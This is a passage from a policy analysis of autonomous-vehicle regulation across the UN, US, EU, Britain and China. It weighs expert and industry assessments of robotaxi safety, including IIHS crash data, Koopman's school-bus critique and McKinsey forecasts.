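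An EU approval lets a manufacturer sell the vehicle, but each member state decides whether and where a driverless service may run, so a city also needs to check the national operating permit. The EU will probably add Regulation 185 to its approval system, which would extend the safety case approach to Level 3 cars now covered by Regulation 157.

Britain has written a safety level into law. The Scottish Law Commission, working with its counterpart for England and Wales, had compared three standards before the government drafted the legislation:

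| Option | Required level of safety |
|---|---|
| A | As safe as a competent and careful driver |
| B | As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident |
| C | Safer than the average human driver |

Some respondents to the consultation thought all three options were too low, and others wanted a standard that officials could measure. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows the first option. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety in Britain overall. Like the UN rules, it gives no figure for hazard detection.

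Under the Act, a company must be responsible for each authorised vehicle, and the person in the driver's seat is not responsible for how it drives while the system is on. A service with nobody in charge of the vehicle needs a licensed operator. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and inspectors can investigate incidents without having to assign blame. Most of this depends on unfinished secondary rules. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026. Pilots that resemble taxis need the consent of the local licensing authority, which gives cities a say that many American cities lack.

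China is using the GTR as a base and adding tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records its representative telling the UN working party that the national rule followed the draft GTR, with additional, more detailed provisions. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the mandatory standard was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026. The standard sets minimum safety requirements for different levels of automation, adds measures against misuse and overreliance, and introduces standardised test scenarios. If the scenarios have published pass marks, which Regulation 185 lacks, outsiders will be able to compare cars from different makers on the same hazards. For now, companies in China depend on local permits and pilot approvals.

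### Five questions for each jurisdiction

A regulator may have powers that it cannot use yet, so the table separates rules in force from those that have not yet taken effect. "Hazard test" means a pass mark for how well a driverless vehicle detects and responds to hazards.

| Jurisdiction | Numerical hazard test? | Driver-monitoring standard? | Rule on remote staff? | Mandatory incident reporting? | Power to suspend? |
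|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, from January 2027 | No | For handing control back at Level 3; Regulation 171 covers Level 2 | Left to the second phase | Yes, by the manufacturer | The approving authority can withdraw an approval |
| United States, federal | No; FMVSS 127 will test emergency braking only | No | No | Yes, for crashes | Recalls, but no operating permit to suspend |
| California | No | No | Yes, on training and a 30-second emergency phone line | Yes | Yes; used against Cruise and Waymo |
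| European Union | For some scenarios, such as cut-ins | Yes, through Regulation 171 and mandatory distraction warnings | Yes; remote staff may intervene but not drive | Yes | Yes, through approvals and national permits |
| Britain | No | Regulation 171 is the international reference for Level 2 | Duties on licensed operators, not yet fully in force | Planned under the 2024 Act | Yes in the 2024 Act, not yet fully in force |
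| China | Standard scenarios in a rule awaiting approval in June 2026 | In a 2025 draft for Level 2 cars | Staffing ratio, since relaxed | Yes, for pilot services | Yes, through local permits |

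## Weighing expert assessments of readiness

Most jurisdictions have no official test of how well a driverless car drives, so officials often turn to experts. Much of the experts' apparently wide disagreement disappears once it is clear what each of them is judging. An assessor should ask which system and roads the verdict covers, what evidence supports it, what the expert stands to gain, and what finding would change the expert's mind.

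In July 2026, IIHS president David Harkey concluded in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". His conclusion covers only Waymo, because the other companies had not published their driverless mileage. It applies to four cities between 2021 and 2024, before Waymo carried passengers on freeways and before the software release that caused its cars to drive past school buses.

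The researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers. Insurers fund IIHS and have no obvious reason to favor a robotaxi company, although the mileage data came from Waymo. Harkey also said that current data collection is too poor to monitor a large expansion, so the verdict gives little support for expanding on that scale.

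### The case that delay costs lives

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon at Geisinger Health System in Pennsylvania, makes the best-known argument for moving faster. Researchers sometimes stop a medical trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving others a placebo. Slotkin argued in The New York Times that Waymo's results call for the same response. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the passage and remarks that the essay sounds as if Waymo had paid for it. Slotkin denies being paid by any such company or having a financial interest in one, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians. It asked states to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" and called for standard federal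 reporting from every company.

The comparison with a clinical trial is only partly apt. Trials assign patients at random, test one fixed treatment, and usually let a board independent of the sponsor decide whether to stop early. Waymo changes its software often, and its own employees wrote the study of 56.7 million miles that the letter cites. The IIHS result provides some independent evidence about ordinary crashes on city streets, but not about deaths or freeways.

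The harm from delaying robotaxis depends on how far they would have driven. Suppose a city postpones for a year a service that would have covered 20 million miles. At the national rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over that distance leads to about 0.2 deaths, which is the most that robotaxis could prevent. Waymo's record suggests there would be 40 to 60 fewer injury crashes over the same distance, depending on the correction for unreported crashes. That harm is substantial, but much smaller than the planeload of people a day that Slotkin describes, which is the toll of all driving in the country.

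Asked about school buses in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin said that people pass them illegally hundreds of thousands of times a year, whereas a software update can quickly correct a robot. The claim about software updates has since looked weaker, as most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo's update.

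Waymo claims less than some of its supporters do. Kristofer Kusano, who oversees its safety data research, called the evidence "quite conclusive" in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but only in comparison with average drivers in the cities where Waymo operates. NetChoice, a technology trade group, uses the same record to oppose any requirement for a human backup. Trauma researchers in Toronto who studied several adoption scenarios saw "tremendous potential" in self-driving cars, but said in the University of Toronto's *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?* that achieving it would require appropriate regulation and oversight.

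### Too few miles, and too much in company hands

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports doubts from independent researchers. Henry Liu, who leads the Mcity transport research centre at the University of Michigan, called the companies' numbers "very good and promising" but said that outsiders lack the raw data. He wants experiments that control for weather and road conditions. Waymo replied that it already publishes crash and location data.

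Waymo's fatal crash rate doesn't yet show much about how deadly its cars are. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes, neither of which it caused. The result, one per 64 million miles, is worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million, but an average fleet would have had two or more deaths over that distance almost half the time. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles, still with only two fatal crashes if the Los Angeles Times' list is complete. That rate, one per 136 million miles, is better than average, but an average fleet would do at least that well about a third of the time.

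Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, has estimated that judging the safety of autonomous cars would take about 2 billion miles of driving, and more recently gave a figure of a billion in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. The lower figure is reasonable if the cars are much safer than people. Average drivers would have 12 or 13 deaths in a billion miles. A fleet with half their death rate would have about six, and a fleet no safer than average drivers would have that few by chance only about one time in 30. Proving a smaller improvement would take more miles.

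Koopman also points out that empty cars make robotaxis look safer in the comparison. An ordinary taxi carries its driver all the time and a passenger about half the time, or 1.5 people on average. A robotaxi that is empty half the time and otherwise carries one person averages 0.5. It would therefore harm a third as many of its own occupants even if it crashed as often. Empty seats don't reduce injuries to pedestrians or people in other cars, so those injuries are a better test of the driving.

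Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that a safety claim means little without information on how much human help the cars receive, and no company publishes how often its remote workers intervene.

Some experts have become less critical as autonomous vehicles have driven more miles. In October 2026, Raifman told the Los Angeles Times that, in the places where they are allowed to operate today, autonomous vehicles are "likely quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions". In the same article, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that the best systems crash less often than people, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry. An official deciding on a Zoox or Tesla service should therefore not rely on praise for Waymo.

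Zipper also objects that extra travel could increase total crashes even if every car were safer. If automated cars crash 20% less per mile but people travel 30% more, crashes rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. The objection is strong when the safety improvement is small. With the 68% reduction that IIHS measured, however, total driving would have to more than triple before crashes increased.

### Repeated failures as evidence about the company

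Koopman's harshest criticism concerns school buses. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, written after the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, Koopman asks whether a robotaxi behaves at least as safely as a careful and competent human would in each situation. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo declined. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped buses as outside its operational design domain (ODD) until it could handle them, for instance by avoiding published bus stops at pick-up times.

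Koopman also disputes Waymo's explanation that its cars stopped and then moved off to clear the bus's path. Koopman writes that in many of the videos, the car never visibly stopped or slowed. If so, the fix addressed only part of the problem, which would help explain why incidents continued.

The essay's numerical comparison is weaker. It compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymos, or 12%, with roughly 1% for Austin's residents. But in late 2025 Waymo's fleet of some 3,000 cars drove about 2 million miles a week, nearly three times as much per car as a typical private car. Adjusted for mileage, Waymo's rate was perhaps four times the human one rather than twelve. That still contradicts the idea that its cars were better than people around school buses at that time.

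By mid-2026, Koopman and the journalist Junko Yoshida had counted three failed quick fixes by Waymo, for buses, floods and construction zones. They argue in Phil and Junko's *Weekly News* that this pattern undermines trust in the company's testing. The pattern supports their doubts about Waymo's first remedies more than it supports doubts about the safety of the whole fleet, because Waymo's injury rate stayed low throughout.

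Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, considers the trustworthiness of developers the best proxy for the safety of their vehicles (Stanford CIS, 2026). An assessor can apply this by listing a company's past safety statements, such as "fixed" or "no injuries", and checking how many proved true.

### Doubts about supervised cars

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, directs her strongest criticism at cars that still need a driver. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, from the Board's March 2026 meeting on the two BlueCruise crashes, she said that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking together cut rear-end crashes by half in an IIHS study, but that the evidence for partial automation is "not as promising". She says she uses adaptive cruise control but avoids lane centring because "I will get distracted".

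The remarks also cite a 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which drivers learned the sequence of their car's alerts and did other things in the gaps. Stricter timers may therefore become less effective as owners get used to them, so an assessor should test a driver monitoring system on people who have used it for months.

The NTSB has no product to sell, but because it investigates crashes, it never sees the ones a system prevented. Its view needs support from fleet data, and the IIHS comparison of cars with and without partial automation provides some. Tesla is the main dissenter. Homendy might reasonably change her position if an independent study of recent systems, with matched drivers and roads, found that they prevent crashes.

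### Surveys and forecasts

Industry surveys mostly cover when a product will arrive rather than whether it will be safe, and their predictions about timing have often been wrong. Respondents to McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* expected private cars that could drive themselves on highways by 2024 or 2025, and those from start-ups were more optimistic than the rest. Robotaxis expanded in those years, but carmakers did not put Level 4 private cars on sale.

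The consultancy repeated the exercise in January 2025 with 91 decision-makers, 43 from the European Union, 35 from North America and 13 from Asia, according to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports how their expected dates had moved since 2023:

| Use | Expected in 2023 | Expected in 2025 | State in December 2026 |
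|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 | Thousands of cars, mostly in the US and China |
| Level 4 city driving in private cars | 2030 | 2032 | Tesla plans first Cybercab deliveries this month |
| Fully autonomous trucks | 2031 | 2032 | In freight service on Texas freeways |

If Tesla delivers cars that work without supervision, the second forecast will have been about six years too late. The sample also has few Asian respondents, although China is one of the industry's two leaders. Many of those surveyed work for companies that sell the technology, and McKinsey advises such companies. The academic survey by Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, has a different kind of sponsor but predates most driverless mileage.

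Respondents ranked high costs as the largest obstacle, ahead of liability and regulation. This ranking is in tension with the view of François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), he acknowledged that a decade of early predictions had not come true and said that the new global rules would break the deadlock. Guichard's forum wrote those rules, and Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, so both had reason to stress the rules' importance.

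Current forecasts for 2035 differ partly because they count different things:

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2035 | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency | 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis in service | Growth of 56% to 81% every year from 8,000 in 2025 |
| S&P Global Mobility | Autonomous vehicles at 0.5% of the US market, or 85,000, and 1.3% of new sales in China | Share of the market, so the total in service could be much larger |
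| World Economic Forum | Robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities; about 4% of new personal cars at Level 4 | Level 2 stays cheaper and easier to approve |

The growth rates in the first row use the agency's own starting point. IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* reports that the fleet more than doubled in 2025, so even the top of the range assumes slower growth, though sustained for ten years. The New Republic, which reported the S&P figures, gives the Chinese share as 825,000 cars, but 1.3% of the 25 million annual sales it also quotes would be about 325,000. Lei Xing, an independent analyst of the Chinese car industry, told the magazine that Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai together had about 3,000 robotaxis in China, "a drop in the ocean".

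Forecasters expect Europe to move later. Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles*, which summarises the Forum's paper, forecasts that Europe will stay cautious until at least 2030. But the University of St. Gallen (2026) reports that Chinese companies are already running pilots in Europe, including WeRide and Apollo Go in Switzerland. The university produced its report with Mobileye, which sells automated driving technology. European authorities will often have to judge cars whose driving record comes mainly from China.

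Under these forecasts, most private cars will still need a driver. In McKinsey's survey, 49% of respondents expected the mass market in 2035 to centre on advanced Level 2 systems, and 39% expected Level 3 or higher, down from 52% in 2023. The World Economic Forum (2025) also expects Level 2 to dominate for a decade. If the forecasts are right, the supervision problem that worries Homendy will affect far more people than any fault in a robotaxi.

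In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicts that the success of American self-driving cars by 2036 will depend on Waymo and Zoox. He writes that "no one else matters" and that the key measure is how often humans intervene. Tesla's fleet of more than a thousand robotaxis already casts doubt on the claim that no other company matters. The rate of human intervention is a good measure, and close to what Cummings asks for.

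### Which disagreements more data could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. In New York, the group Impact NYC reported that Waymo has more crashes with a serious injury or death than the city's for-hire cars, but Miller, a transport writer, says the finding is wrong. A comparison that used the same definition of a serious crash and matched the miles and types of street would show who is right. Another dispute is about the cost of detecting hazards. The New Republic reports that a lidar sensor can now cost as little as $200, down from more than $50,000 a decade ago, which weakens the argument that only camera-based cars are affordable.

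More data will not settle whom a company may expose to risk. Suppose everyone agreed that a fleet prevents 50 injury crashes a year in a city and illegally passes 20 school buses. By Slotkin's reasoning, the cars should keep running while the company repairs the fault. Koopman would keep them away from the buses, arguing that Waymo is gambling with other people's children and that "it is not their gamble to make". Replying to a reader, Koopman concedes that judging robotaxis incident by incident may not be best on purely utilitarian grounds, but expects society to demand it. A city can adopt either position, but it should say which one it has chosen and not present the choice as a conclusion from the crash data.

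The burden of proof is the other question of values. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom* (Hatlestad, 2026), an essay by a climate campaigner who opposes Waymo's expansion, reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants companies to "prove it before you deploy it". The doctors' letter puts more of the burden on governments, which would have to justify their restrictions. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, given to the US Senate, Smith rejects the idea that caution kills people and attributes the deaths to carelessness about road safety in general, since other rich countries have far fewer deaths without robotaxis.

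A company cannot fully meet Lurie's demand when it comes to crash rates, because only a large driverless service drives enough miles to measure them, as Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* explains. It can still prove many specific abilities beforehand, such as stopping for a school bus or staying out of a closed lane, with a specialist behind the wheel. A city could require that proof first, then let the fleet grow in steps, basing each step on the injury record of the last.
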